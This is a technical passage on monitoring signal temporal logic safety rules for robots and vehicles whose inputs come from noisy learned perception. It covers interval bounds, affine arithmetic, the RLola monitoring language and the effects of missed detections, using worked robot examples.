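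Other papers start from errors in the physical quantities rather than in the margins. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses the same inequalities for minima and maxima, and assumes that every predicate function has a Lipschitz constant. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves by induction that the robustness then has a Lipschitz constant too, but does not give its value. For rules made of minima and maxima, the largest constant among the predicates is also a Lipschitz constant for the robustness. Suppose a rule uses g − 8c, the rewritten time-to-collision margin, and the gap g and the closing speed c may each be off by up to 0.1 in their own units. The margin may then be off by up to 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. If the rule combines this margin with a clearance margin through minima and maxima, over any number of frames, its robustness may also be off by at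 most 0.9.

The bound cannot be tightened without more information about the errors. If every estimate is too high by exactly e, as with an offset that all frames share, the robustness is too high by the same amount.

### Intervals and the three verdicts

Because the calculation is monotone, the monitor can use a separate error bound for each predicate. Interval semantics evaluates the rule on the predicates' lower bounds to get a lower bound on its robustness, and on their upper bounds to get an upper bound. The table gives Baird and colleagues' rules, rewritten for past-time operators.

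| Formula | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| μ | the smallest value h may have | the largest value h may have |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of the two lower bounds | the smaller of the two upper bounds |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of the two lower bounds | the larger of the two upper bounds |
| H[a,b] φ | the minimum of the lower bounds over the window | the minimum of the upper bounds over the window |
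| O[a,b] φ | the maximum of the lower bounds over the window | the maximum of the upper bounds over the window |

For the robot, the estimated robustness is 0.5 for the clearance part and 0.2 for the speed part. With an error radius of 0.3 for clearance and 0.1 for speed, the bounds on the whole rule are

lower: min(0.5 − 0.3, 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.1

upper: min(0.5 + 0.3, 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3

The lower bound is not negative, so the verdict is certified safe. The true robustness is 0.3, at the upper end of the interval, because the speed estimate in frame 4 is wrong by the full 0.1. A radius of 0.3 for both parts gives an interval of −0.1 to 0.5 and an unknown verdict, as it did earlier for the whole rule. The monitor can certify this rule only with the tighter speed bound, even though clearance has the larger error.

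The monitor reports a violation only if the upper bound is negative. If the network had put the pedestrian at 1.6 m in frame 5, that frame's margin would be −0.4, and at most −0.1 after allowing for the error. The other frames could not raise the minimum, so the monitor would report a violation. At an estimated 1.8 m, the upper bound would be +0.1 and the verdict would be unknown.

Radii can also differ between frames. Suppose fog raises the clearance radius to 0.8 in frame 1, while it stays at 0.3 in the others. The lower bounds on the five margins are then 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and their minimum is still 0.2. Using a radius of 0.8 for the whole window would have given a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The fog doesn't lower the minimum here because the pedestrian was far away in frame 1.

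Baird and colleagues prove that the interval always contains the true robustness, provided that every input lies within its own interval. In *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals*, Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) use three numbers instead of intervals: 1 for a condition that certainly holds, −1 for one that certainly fails and 0 for an undecided one. They then take minima and maxima as before. With a radius of 0.3 for speed, the speed condition is −1 in frame 1 and 0 in the other four frames, so "at some time" gives 0. The clearance condition is 1 in every frame. The smaller of 1 and 0 is 0, so the verdict is unknown. Intervals give the same verdict, but they also show how much better the estimates would have to be to settle it.

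The logic in that paper has operators for space as well as time. One example rule requires at least one air-quality station within 10 km to measure less than 400 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre. The spatial operators also consist of minima and maxima, taken over places. Visconti and colleagues prove that if the ends of the input intervals move by less than δ, the ends of the robustness interval also move by less than δ.

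### Negation

If φ has robustness ρ, then "not φ" has robustness −ρ. Changing the sign leaves the size of an error unchanged, so negation is 1-Lipschitz. But it is not monotone, since a higher robustness for φ means a lower one for "not φ". Upper and lower bounds therefore swap places and change sign, so if the robustness of φ lies between −0.1 and 0.5, that of "not φ" lies between −0.5 and 0.1.

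A monitor that allows only for overestimates of clearance can certify "the pedestrian is at least 2 m away" but not "the docking station is at most 2 m away", even with the same distance estimator. The margin for the second rule is 2 − d, which is too large when d is underestimated, so the monitor also needs a bound on underestimates. Moving every "not" into the predicates shows which side of each estimate needs a bound, but does not remove the need for it. Often no negation remains. For example, "if the clearance is below 2 m, the speed is at most 0.5 m/s" becomes "the clearance is at least 2 m or the speed is at most 0.5 m/s".

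Negation can also make the interval wider than necessary. For example, the rule "the clearance is at least 2 m, or it is not" always holds. If the margin lies between −0.1 and 0.5, its negative lies between −0.5 and 0.1, and the larger of the two has bounds of −0.1 and 0.5. The monitor therefore outputs unknown, because the margin appears twice in the rule.

Baird and colleagues prove that the interval is exact if the rule has no negation and each of its predicates rises with every input and has an exact range. The robot's rule meets these conditions when its inputs are clearance and the negative of speed. They also measured how much too wide the interval was on a simulated control task whose rule contains predicates together with their opposites. The interval was exact in 107 of 119 time steps and at most 10% too wide in 116. Computing it took 0.0014 s per step on average, compared with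 0.015 s for an exact calculation by optimisation.

### "Until"

Many versions of signal temporal logic include "φ until ψ", which requires ψ to hold at some moment in a window and φ to hold at every moment before it. Its robustness is

max over moments s in the window of min( ρ(ψ, s), the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) before s )

Suppose the robot must keep at least 2 m of clearance until its speed is at most 1.1 m/s, counting from frame 1. In frame 4, the estimated speed margin is 0.2, and the smallest clearance margin in frames 1 to 3 is 0.6. Switching to the speed condition in frame 4 therefore scores 0.2, the smaller of the two. Switching in frame 3 scores 0.0, and switching in frame 5 scores 0.1. The robustness is the best score, 0.2, whereas the true values give 0.3.

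The formula for "until" contains only minima and maxima, so "until" is monotone and 1-Lipschitz in the margins, and the induction needs just one more step. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) handles "until" in a separate lemma before proving a theorem for the whole logic. With radii of 0.3 for clearance and 0.1 for speed, the robustness of the robot's "until" rule lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the monitor can certify the rule. "Since", the past-time counterpart, works the same way with time reversed.

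### Runs that are only partly visible

The same intervals can represent data that the monitor does not have. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, define the robust satisfaction interval of an unfinished run as the range of robustness over every way the run could continue. To compute it, they give each predicate its actual value at the moments the monitor has seen and its full range of possible values at later moments.

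They assume exact measurements, but a monitor of learned perception can use an error interval for each frame it has seen. For example, a forward-looking rule might require clearance to be at least 2 m now and for the next four frames. If the detector covers 10 m, the margin of an unseen frame is between −2 and 8. With the robot's clearance estimates and a radius of 0.3, the interval changes as follows.

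| After frame | Estimated margin in that frame | Robustness of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −2 to 1.4 | unknown |
| 2 | 0.6 | −2 to 0.9 | unknown |
| 3 | 0.8 | −2 to 0.9 | unknown |
| 4 | 0.7 | −2 to 0.9 | unknown |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | certified safe |

An "always" rule can fail early, since one frame with a margin certainly below zero settles it, but the monitor cannot confirm that the rule holds until the window ends. The reverse is true of an "at some time" rule, which can pass early but cannot fail until the window ends. This adds numerical margins to the three-valued scheme that Bollig describes. Deshmukh and colleagues used this approach to stop long simulations as soon as the outcome was certain, which saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments and added less than 1% overhead.

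The recursive calculation can give exactly this range only for a restricted set of rules, although their paper states that it does so for any rule. For an unseen frame, the calculation gives the rule "the clearance is at least 2 m, or it is not" bounds of −2 and 8, even though the rule's robustness can never be negative. The interval is still safe to use, but it can be wider than necessary.

A past-time rule needs no future frames, but it lacks data at the start of a run and whenever a frame is missing. Visconti and colleagues use intervals to handle missing data in a network of more than 80 air-quality stations in Lombardy, which report hourly but sometimes fail to transmit. They give a missing hour the widest possible interval instead of interpolating between its neighbours. If the rule requires the level to be below 400 at some time in three hours, a single low reading satisfies it, whatever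 the levels were in the missing hours. For an "always" rule, a missing reading prevents certification until the value arrives or the hour leaves the window.

When a late value arrives, their algorithm replaces the wide interval with a narrower one, assuming that the new interval always lies inside the old one. A neural network may break that assumption. If it first estimates that a pedestrian is 2.4 to 3.0 m away and later revises this to 2.1 to 2.3 m for the same frame, at least one of the intervals was wrong, and the monitor should not simply adopt the narrower one.

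A long window does not slow these calculations down much. Deshmukh and colleagues adapt a method that keeps only values that could still become the minimum. When a new margin arrives, the monitor deletes all larger stored margins. For the estimates 1.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, it holds 0.6 and 0.7 after the fourth frame and only 0.5 after the fifth. The oldest stored value is always the current minimum. Interval semantics needs two such lists per window, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper.

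### Which errors a minimum selects

The worst-case error bound is the same for "always" and "at some time", but "always" tends to underestimate the margin and "at some time" tends to overestimate it. For example, if the true margin is the same in every frame, "always" returns the estimate from the frame with the most negative error. This bias remains after averaging over many windows, even if the errors in single frames average zero.

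For independent errors with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the average smallest error in n frames is

E[min] = n ∫ x · f(x) · (1 − F(x))ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where f is the density of the normal distribution and F(x) is the probability of an error below x. The factor f(x) stands for one frame having error x, the factor (1 − F(x))ⁿ⁻¹ for all the others having larger errors, and n for the choice of frame.

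| Frames in the window | Average smallest error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −1.16 |
| 17 | −1.79 |
| 100 | −2.51 |

The longest window that Hoxha and colleagues test is 17 frames. Suppose that a pedestrian stays 2.1 m away, the minimum allowed distance is 2 m, and the distance error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The true margin is 0.1 m throughout, but the smallest of 17 estimated margins averages about −0.08 m. A monitor that used this estimate without correction would usually raise a false alarm. The effect reverses for "at some time", which uses the largest margin. If the robot moves at a steady 1.2 m/s, the limit is 1.1 m/s, and the speed error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the true margin is −0.1 m/s. The largest of 17 estimated margins averages about +0.08 m/s, so the same monitor would usually give false assurance.

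Subtracting an error radius puts the lower bound further below the true robustness, on average, for "always" than for "at some time". With a radius of 0.3 and a steady signal, the average gap is 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48 for "always" and 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 for "at some time". The pedestrian therefore has to stay about 2.48 m away before the average lower bound for "always" reaches zero. Both bounds are valid as long as no error exceeds 0.3, but if the radius is too small, the bound for "at some time" has a much smaller margin. How likely the radius is to be too small depends on how the errors in the window combine.

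The bias depends on the shape of the signal. If the pedestrian comes a full metre closer in one frame than in all the others, the minimum almost always falls on that frame and has that frame's error, which averages zero. Adding 0.18 to every "always" estimate would correct the bias on average for a steady signal, but would overstate the robustness by 0.18 for a signal with a single dip. The bias also disappears if all frames share the same error, because the minimum then shifts by exactly that error.

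Results from Hoxha and colleagues on Waymo driving data fit this pattern. One of their monitors estimates the predicates frame by frame, then takes the minimum or maximum over five frames. For one safety-critical predicate, with a radius of 2.03 for both operators, it wrongly certified 1.4% of the moments that violated the "always" rule and 6.0% of those that violated the "at some time" rule. A second monitor, whose network predicts the value for the whole window directly, had rates of 7.4% and 9.8%. The "at some time" rate was therefore about 4.3 times the "always" rate for the monitor that selects among noisy frames, but only about 1.3 times for the other. This is weak evidence, because the two rules fail at different moments and their violations may not be equally easy to recognise.

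### Smooth approximations add their own error

A minimum depends on one input at a time, which makes it awkward for methods that improve a plan in small steps by following the slope of the robustness. Welikala and colleagues study smooth replacements. One of them, the quasi-minimum, is

−(1/k) · ln( e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ) )

where k is a sharpness parameter. The result is never above the true minimum and at most (ln n)/k below it. The gap is largest when all the inputs are equal. A quasi-maximum is the mirror image and lies up to (ln n)/k above the true maximum. The other two replacements, the soft-minimum and soft-maximum, are weighted averages that give most of the weight to the smallest or the largest inputs. They err in the opposite directions. For k = 10, the robot's estimated margins give:

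| Replacement | Margins | Exact value | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimum | clearance | 0.5 | 0.456 |
| Soft-minimum | clearance | 0.5 | 0.552 |
| Quasi-maximum | speed | 0.2 | 0.241 |
| Soft-maximum | speed | 0.2 | 0.155 |

Using the quasi-minimum and quasi-maximum throughout gives 0.230 for the robot's whole rule, compared with an exact value of 0.2 on the estimates. In a less favourable case, smoothing alone can reverse a verdict. With k = 10 and 17 frames, the quasi-maximum can be up to 0.283 too high. If a robot moves at a constant 1.2 m/s where the limit is 1.1 m/s, its true robustness for "at some time" is −0.1, but its smooth robustness is +0.183, even with perfect speed measurements.

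The perception error does not grow with nesting, but the smoothing error does. Welikala and colleagues give rules for tracking both, in which every operator adds its own smoothing term. If each operator i combines nᵢ values, the deviation along a chain of nested operators is at most

e + (ln n₁ + ln n₂ + …)/k

For three nested windows of 17 frames each and k = 10, the smoothing terms add up to 0.85. Raising k to 100 cuts this to 0.085, though the function then bends almost as sharply as the exact minimum.

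Combining the quasi-minimum with the soft-maximum gives a smooth robustness that never exceeds the exact one, so a positive value proves that the rule holds for the monitor's inputs. Combining the soft-minimum with the quasi-maximum gives a value that never falls below the exact one, so a negative value proves a violation. Neither combination accounts for perception errors, and the soft-maximum is also not monotone. If the robot's speed margin in frame 3 rises from 0 to 0.05, the soft-maximum falls from 0.155 to 0.153, because the weighted average now gives more weight to a below-average value. Applying the soft-maximum to lower bounds on the inputs therefore may not give a lower bound on the result. Smooth robustness is useful for planning and training, but monitoring does not require slopes, so a monitor can compute its verdict with exact minima and maxima.

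### True-or-false readings

Some monitors receive only a yes or no for each predicate, for instance when the network itself decides whether the path is clear. If a pedestrian is 2.2 m away in one frame but the network estimates 1.9 m, a predicate with a 2 m threshold changes from true to false, and so does "always". The verdict stays wrong until that frame leaves the window, which takes 1.7 s for a window of 17 frames at ten frames per second. A monitor with access to the estimate would compute a margin of −0.1 m, allow for an error of 0.3 m and output unknown. For "at some time", a single false "yes" is enough to hide a violation.

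The 1-Lipschitz result still holds for such readings, but it is not useful. With true as 1 and false as 0, a wrong reading is an error of 1, so the result allows the rule's value to be wrong by 1, which is the entire range. Letting the network output "undecided" for close cases helps, because the monitor can propagate that output with the three-valued method. However, identifying close cases again requires an error bound on the quantity behind the output.

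## Shared offsets and accumulated errors

Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value but does not record how values are related, which causes the dependency problem. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quantity x that lies between −10 and 10. The difference x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic computes its bounds as −10 − 10 and 10 − (−10), which gives a range of −20 to 20.

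A monitor often compares two values from the same sensor. At the robot's crossing, the estimated clearance falls from 2.7 m in frame 4 to 2.5 m in frame 5. If each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.3 m in either direction, interval arithmetic puts the change between −0.8 and 0.4 m. But if part of the error is the same in both frames, that part cancels and the true range of the change is narrower.

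### What interval monitoring leaves undecided

Because of the dependency problem, intervals can also leave the rule "the clearance is at least 2 m, or it is not" undecided, although it always holds. The three-valued monitor of Visconti and colleagues likewise gives this rule a 0, for undecided, whenever the clearance may lie on either side of 2 m.

This does not contradict their theorems. One theorem shows that the robustness interval and the three-valued verdict always agree, so an interval containing zero corresponds to a verdict of 0. Another shows that small enough changes in the input do not change the verdict. Both compare the interval calculation with a three-valued semantics that already gives this rule a 0, and neither guarantees a definite verdict whenever the readings justify one.

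*A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three properties of a monitor. A monitor is sound if its definite verdicts are correct for every true history that fits the readings. It is complete if it always returns some verdict, even "inconclusive". It is conclusive if it returns "inconclusive" only when one history that fits the readings satisfies the rule and another violates it. A monitor with all three properties is exact. By these definitions, interval monitoring is sound and complete but not conclusive.

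*A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) proves that exact monitoring is NP-complete, even under the independent errors that Visconti and colleagues assume. Evaluating a rule on intervals takes only polynomial time, so it cannot be exact for all rules unless P = NP. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which implies that evaluating each condition separately and combining the results loses nothing when errors are independent. The proof turns any formula of true-or-false variables into a rule by replacing each variable with "x is above 0" and its negation with "x is below 0". If every sensor reads 0 with some noise, each x may be positive or negative, so exact monitoring requires determining whether any combination of truth values satisfies the formula. The paper adds that such cases are unlikely in practice because they require readings that carry no information.

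Intervals are enough for many safety rules. For example, the exactness result of Baird and colleagues covers the robot's crossing rule as long as the errors are independent.

### A constant offset plus fresh noise

The measurement standard ISO 5725 distinguishes trueness, which is how close the average of many readings comes to the true value, from precision, which is how close the readings are to one another. The 2022 paper turns this into an error model. Each reading m(t) is the true value τ(t) plus an offset o, which stays the same for the whole run, plus a noise term e, which is new each time. If B is the largest possible offset and N the largest possible noise, a true history τ is consistent with the readings when

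∃ o ∈ [−B, B]  ∀ t  ∃ e ∈ [−N, N] :  τ(t) + o + e = m(t)

Because "there is an offset" comes before "for every time", a single offset has to explain all the readings. If each reading could have its own offset, the model would be the same as an independent error of up to B + N.

Suppose a quantity must stay between 2 and 5, B and N are both 0.5, and two of the readings are 5.7 and 1.6. The true values lie between 4.7 and 6.7 and between 0.6 and 2.6. Both ranges include allowed values, so an interval monitor outputs unknown. For the first true value to be at most 5, the offset and noise must add up to at least 0.7, so the offset must be at least 0.2. For the second to be at least 2, they must add up to −0.4 or less, so the offset must be at most 0.1. No offset meets both conditions, so the rule is certainly violated at one or both of the times, although the readings do not determine which.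 The example comes from the 2022 paper, which prints the second reading as 2.6. With that value, an offset of 0.2 would meet both conditions. The argument works only if the second reading is below 1.7.

The shared offset helps here because the rule limits the quantity from both sides. If a rule only sets a minimum clearance, the largest offset and the largest noise can occur together in all frames at once, so the bounds based on B + N are already exact. The robot's clearance errors run from −0.1 to +0.3 m, which fits an offset of 0.1 m with noise of up to 0.2 m. Splitting the 0.3 m this way does not improve the verdict on the crossing rule, but it does improve calculations that add or subtract estimates.

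### Slack variables and affine arithmetic

A slack variable is a symbol for an unknown number between −1 and 1. With one slack variable Δ for the offset and a new one, εₜ, for the noise in each frame, the robot's clearance is

dₜ = mₜ + 0.1·Δ + 0.2·εₜ

An expression of this kind, a number plus multiples of slack variables, is an affine form. A monitor calculates with affine forms as follows:

1. To add or subtract two forms, it adds or subtracts their central numbers and the coefficients of each slack variable.
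2. To multiply a form by a known constant, it multiplies the central number and every coefficient.
3. To get a range, it adds up the sizes of the coefficients, ignoring their signs, and goes that far above and below the central number.

The third step discards the connections between values, so the monitor leaves it until last. For the change in clearance between frames 4 and 5,

d₅ − d₄ = (2.5 − 2.7) + (0.1 − 0.1)·Δ + 0.2·ε₅ − 0.2·ε₄ = −0.2 + 0.2·ε₅ − 0.2·ε₄

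The offset cancels, so the range is −0.6 to 0.2 m instead of −0.8 to 0.4 m. The true change of 0.2 m is at the upper end of the range.

The gain can be much larger when a system computes speed from successive distances. At ten frames per second, if each distance can be off by up to 0.1 m, the speed error can reach 2 m/s. If 0.09 m of that is a shared offset and 0.01 m is noise, the speed error is at most 0.02 m ÷ 0.1 s = 0.2 m/s.

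The product of two uncertain quantities is not an affine form, so the monitor would have to approximate it and would no longer be exact. The 2022 paper therefore restricts predicates to weighted sums.

In a sum, a shared offset grows. Consider a robot that computes its position by adding up the distances it has moved, each with an offset of up to 0.9 and noise of up to 0.1. After n steps in one direction, its position is

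sum of the readings + 0.9·n·Δ + 0.1·(ε₁ + … + εₙ)

and the error may be as large as n. When the robot reverses, it subtracts distances, and the coefficient of Δ shrinks again. The noise terms keep accumulating in either direction.

| Movement | Error bound from intervals | Error bound from slack variables |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps forward | ±10 | ±10 |
| 10 steps forward, 5 back | ±15 | ±6 |
| 10 steps forward, 10 back | ±20 | ±2 |

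Minima and maxima pass on an accumulated error without enlarging it, but they cannot undo growth that occurred before the predicate was evaluated. Even with a horizon of zero steps, a rule about the robot's current position can depend on every error since the robot started.

### RLola

In the monitoring language Lola, an engineer writes equations between streams of values. Input streams carry sensor readings, output streams compute new values from current and earlier ones, and triggers alert the operator when a condition becomes true. The 2026 paper by Finkbeiner and colleagues on online and offline monitoring develops RLola, which adds slack variables to Lola. A constant slack variable represents an offset, and a stream of slack variables supplies a new noise term at every step.

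Their main example is the warehouse robot used for the figures in the table above. It runs on rails, so its direction is known exactly, but its distance readings have the offset of 0.9 and noise of 0.1. It can move forwards or backwards along four axes, two of them diagonal, and must keep both coordinates between 1 and 5.

The position is a range, so it may lie partly inside and partly outside the limits. RLola avoids an unknown verdict by having the engineer choose a share p. If the range runs from l to u, the condition "above c" counts as true when

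(u − c) / (u − l) > p

For the warehouse robot, p is 0.65, so the trigger does not fire even if 64% of the range is outside the working area, and the absence of a trigger does not certify safety. A monitor that certifies safety needs p = 0, so that the trigger fires as soon as any of the range crosses the limit. With p = 0.5, the error bounds have no effect, because the range is symmetric around its centre and more than half of it lies beyond the limit exactly when the centre does. The share of the range beyond the limit is not a probability, since the error model does not make all values in the range equally likely.

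A monitor that runs indefinitely also needs a fixed amount of memory, but the robot's position gains a new slack variable with every step. The monitor can often merge these variables. Suppose one stream adds 2a at each step and another adds 3a, where a contains a new slack variable εₜ between −1 and 1. After three steps, the slack variables contribute 2·(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃) to the first stream and 3·(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃) to the second. The sum in brackets can take any value from −3 to 3, so the monitor can write it as 3·ε′ and needs to store only the number of steps. Merging loses nothing because every slack variable enters the two streams in the same ratio.

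Finkbeiner and colleagues define a part of the language in which this always works. Each output stream may add fixed multiples of inputs and slack variables to an earlier value, or use an "if" to choose between such expressions. A filter that adds 0.7 of the new reading to 0.3 of its previous output is not allowed, because it scales the earlier value. Every loop through which a stream refers back to itself must also span the same number of steps, which rules out the Fibonacci sequence. Triggers are exempt, because no other stream uses their values. The monitor keeps a separate merged variable for each ratio in which noise enters, so the warehouse robot needs eight, one for each direction of travel.

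Finkbeiner and colleagues also print a translation of the warehouse monitor that replaces the slack variables with counters. It omits the factors 0.1 and 0.9 and uses the signed coefficient of the offset instead of its absolute value. After ten steps to the left, that coefficient is −10 and the noise count is 10. The two cancel, so the computed range for the position has zero width, although the error could be as large as 10. A monitor built from this listing could give false assurance. The group's current tool works with affine forms directly instead of using this translation.

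### A trace that passes online and fails offline

In one recorded run, the warehouse robot first moves diagonally, with a distance reading of 1.131. This puts each coordinate at 0.80, with a range of 0.09 to 1.51. About 64% of the range is below the limit of 1, just under the 65% that would set off the trigger. At the fifth point the share is again below 65%, so the online monitor accepts the run.

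However, the first reading restricts the offset. For the robot to be inside the working area, its true distance must be at least 1.414, which is 0.283 more than the reading. Noise can account for up to 0.1 of that difference, so the offset must account for at least 0.183. But the robot can be inside the area at the fifth point only if the offset has a value that the first reading rules out. No path that matches the readings stays inside the area throughout, so the robot must have left it.

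The offline algorithm finds this by turning the whole run into one set of constraints. These constraints include every reading, every stream equation at every step, the limits of −1 and 1 on each slack variable, and the condition that no trigger is ever true. The solver Z3 then proves that no values satisfy all of them.

The 65% setting accounts for part of the disagreement between the two algorithms. With this setting, the online monitor gave false assurance at both points. A monitor with three verdicts would have output "unknown" at both, and the offline analysis would have changed this to "violated".

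A monitor would have to keep its old equations to reach the same conclusion online. *Stream-based Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2024), the first RLola paper, describes a robot that stands still and measures the same position repeatedly. The later readings can narrow down the earlier ones and so change past verdicts, but only if the monitor still has all the earlier equations, and the researchers chose constant memory instead.

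An offline verdict of "satisfied" requires only one consistent path that avoids the triggers. The algorithm in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* runs the solver twice, once to look for a consistent history that satisfies the rule and once to look for one that violates it. The verdict is "violated" if no history satisfies the rule, "certainly satisfied" if none violates it, and "inconclusive" if the solver finds both kinds. RLola's published encoding searches only for a satisfying history, so its "satisfied" verdict covers both the certainly satisfied and the inconclusive cases.

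The 2022 algorithm handles signal temporal logic with bounded time windows, so its constraints cover only the rule's horizon and do not grow with the length of the run. RLola can also express running totals, such as a position. In one test of the 2022 algorithm, on a rule over five time steps with a model of the system's motion, one solver took about 300 ms and another 9.4 ms, so only the faster one would keep up with ten frames per second. The test is small, and its result follows from the motion model without the readings. The state turns by 45 degrees at each step, so after four steps the monitored coordinate is close to the negative of its starting value and cannot still be above 0.2.

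### Approximating when slack variables cannot merge

*Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) extends online monitoring to rules outside the constant-memory part of RLola. The paper's robot can move in any direction and computes its position from measured acceleration. A noise term then affects the two coordinates in a ratio that depends on the direction, so the terms from different steps no longer merge exactly.

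The possible pairs of coordinates form a zonotope, which in two dimensions is a polygon symmetric around its centre. When the number of slack variables exceeds a limit, the monitor replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that needs fewer variables. The team compared six ways of doing this on ten runs of 1,000 steps. The best method had a false-positive rate of 2.54%, compared with 6.57% for the method that falls back on separate intervals. Every method's approximation error grew over time. In another test, with a limit of 50 slack variables, all the methods took less than 100 microseconds per event.

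The safety of such an approximation depends on the chosen share p. Widening a range by the same amount at both ends moves the share beyond the limit towards 50%. If p is at most 0.5, the monitor therefore still reports every violation that the exact calculation would, but it may add false alarms. If p is above 0.5, as in the warehouse example, it adds no false alarms but may miss violations.

### Measured precision and running times

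To test RLola on the warehouse robot, Finkbeiner and colleagues generated a path that obeys the rule and added errors that follow their model. The error ranges grew over time with all three algorithms, and the interval ranges were the widest because interval arithmetic adds the offset even when the robot reverses. Ordinary Lola, which ignores errors, ran fastest, followed by the interval version and then the exact online version. The running times of these three grew linearly with the length of the run, while the solver's appeared to grow exponentially.

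They also used sensor data from a car on a real road, about 5,500 events, to check whether the drive met the conditions for a valid emissions test. Z3 did not finish the full drive within an hour, so they timed it on the first 200 events. The online monitor reached the expected verdict for most low levels of added noise. It had the most difficulty with a rule that the car may exceed 145 km/h for at most 3% of its motorway time. Many readings were close to 140 km/h, so even a small error could break the rule.

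In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, the newer tool processed the same drive in 0.11 s on average, or about 20 microseconds per event. It failed to reach the expected verdict in the same cases as an older solver-based tool with looser bounds. The paper gives "if" conditions as the suspected cause. When an uncertain value decides which branch applies, the monitor has to use a range that covers both branches, even if its affine forms are exact.

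### When the offset changes with the scene

The offset model comes from work on physical sensors. Finkbeiner and colleagues treat the bounds on a sensor's data sheet as a contract between its manufacturer and the monitor's designer, and every verdict depends on the sensor staying within those bounds. A neural network has no data sheet, and its error depends on the image. Consecutive frames look much alike, so their errors are probably similar, but the error may change when a pedestrian turns or walks into shade.

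Even a small change in the offset between readings can invalidate the reasoning. In the example with readings of 5.7 and 1.6, an offset of 0.2 at the first reading and 0.1 at the second would allow both true values to stay between 2 and 5, so the monitor's verdict of "violated" would be a false alarm. At the crossing, suppose the network overestimates clearance by 0.1 m in sunlight and underestimates it by 0.1 m in shade. If an approaching pedestrian steps out of the shade into sunlight between two frames, the clearance appears to fall by 0.2 m less than it really does. The affine form does not account for this difference because it treats the offset as cancelled. The monitor could therefore miss a violation of a rule that limits how fast the pedestrian may approach. A step from sunlight into shade could instead cause a false alarm.

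One remedy is to let the offset drift by at most γ per frame. RLola can express this as a stream that adds γ times a new slack variable to its previous value. The error in the difference between two estimates k frames apart is at most 2N + k·γ. For noise of 0.2 m and a drift of 0.02 m per frame, this bound is 0.42 m for neighbouring frames and 0.6 m for frames one second apart. The interval bound is also 0.6 m, so the drift model no longer gives a tighter bound after one second. To justify a value for γ, engineers would have to compare the network's errors in successive frames with known true distances. The RLola experiments do not show whether a network's errors are that steady, because Finkbeiner and colleagues generated the errors from their own model or added noise to sensor readings.

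An error may also grow with the distance. If a camera's calibration stretches all distances by 5%, a 0.2 m change in clearance is wrong by 1 cm, but a total of 100 m travelled is wrong by 5 m. The 2022 paper includes a variant in which the noise multiplies the true value instead of adding to it, which requires a solver that can handle products of unknowns.

Without evidence that the offset is steady, the safe choice is to assume that the whole error can change arbitrarily within its limits between measurements, which gives the same bounds as interval arithmetic. This assumption does not loosen the error bound for a rule that only sets a minimum clearance, but it can make the bound ten times as large for speeds computed from successive distances.

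## Missed objects, wrong labels and late measurements

The error bounds for minima and maxima assume that the monitor has an estimate of every true quantity, each with a known maximum error. But an object detector can miss an object, which leaves the monitor with no estimate for it. Suppose a robot must keep at least 2 m from every pedestrian, and two pedestrians stand 1.5 m and 6 m away. The margins are −0.5 and 4. The robustness is the smaller margin, −0.5, so the robot is violating the rule. If the detector misses the nearer pedestrian, the monitor computes a robustness of 4. This is an error of 4.5, even if the detector measures the distance to the other pedestrian perfectly.

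### When the set of objects changes

The proof that taking a minimum cannot enlarge an error pairs each true margin with its own estimate. Here the true margin of −0.5 has no estimate, so the proof does not apply. An engineer could supply one by assigning every missed pedestrian a distance equal to the detector's range, say 10 m. The 1-Lipschitz bound would then hold again, but with an error of 8.5 m. Since no margin can exceed 8 m, a monitor with that error radius could never certify anything.

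Two weaker, one-sided bounds still hold:

- If every real pedestrian has a detection within e of the true distance, the estimated minimum is at most e too high. Ghost objects can only lower it.
- If every detection belongs to a real pedestrian and is within e of the true distance, the estimated minimum is at most e too low. Missed pedestrians can only raise it.

If a rule applies to every person, a monitor needs evidence that the detector has missed nobody before it can certify safety, and evidence that there are no ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there) before it can report a violation. These requirements swap if the rule asks for at least one suitable object, such as a charging station within 5 m. The monitor then takes a maximum over objects, so a ghost station can cause false assurance and a missed one can cause a false alarm.

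A wrong label can remove an object from a rule or add one that doesn't belong. If the network labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, a rule about pedestrians no longer covers that person. If it labels a signpost as a pedestrian, the rule covers a pedestrian who does not exist. An engineer can reduce the first problem by writing the rule for all road users, but other parts of the system may still depend on the label. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, cite the 2018 Uber test vehicle accident in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class for her, so the vehicle could not predict her path.

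The effect of a miss also depends on the time operator. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 m away for five frames and the detector misses them only in frame 3. For "always at least 2 m", the other four frames still give −0.5, so the monitor reports the violation. It would fail to do so only if the detector missed the pedestrian in all five frames. For "at some time in the last five frames, nobody was within 2 m", the single miss causes false assurance. How likely each case is depends on how the detector's errors in successive frames are related.

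### Rules about detected objects

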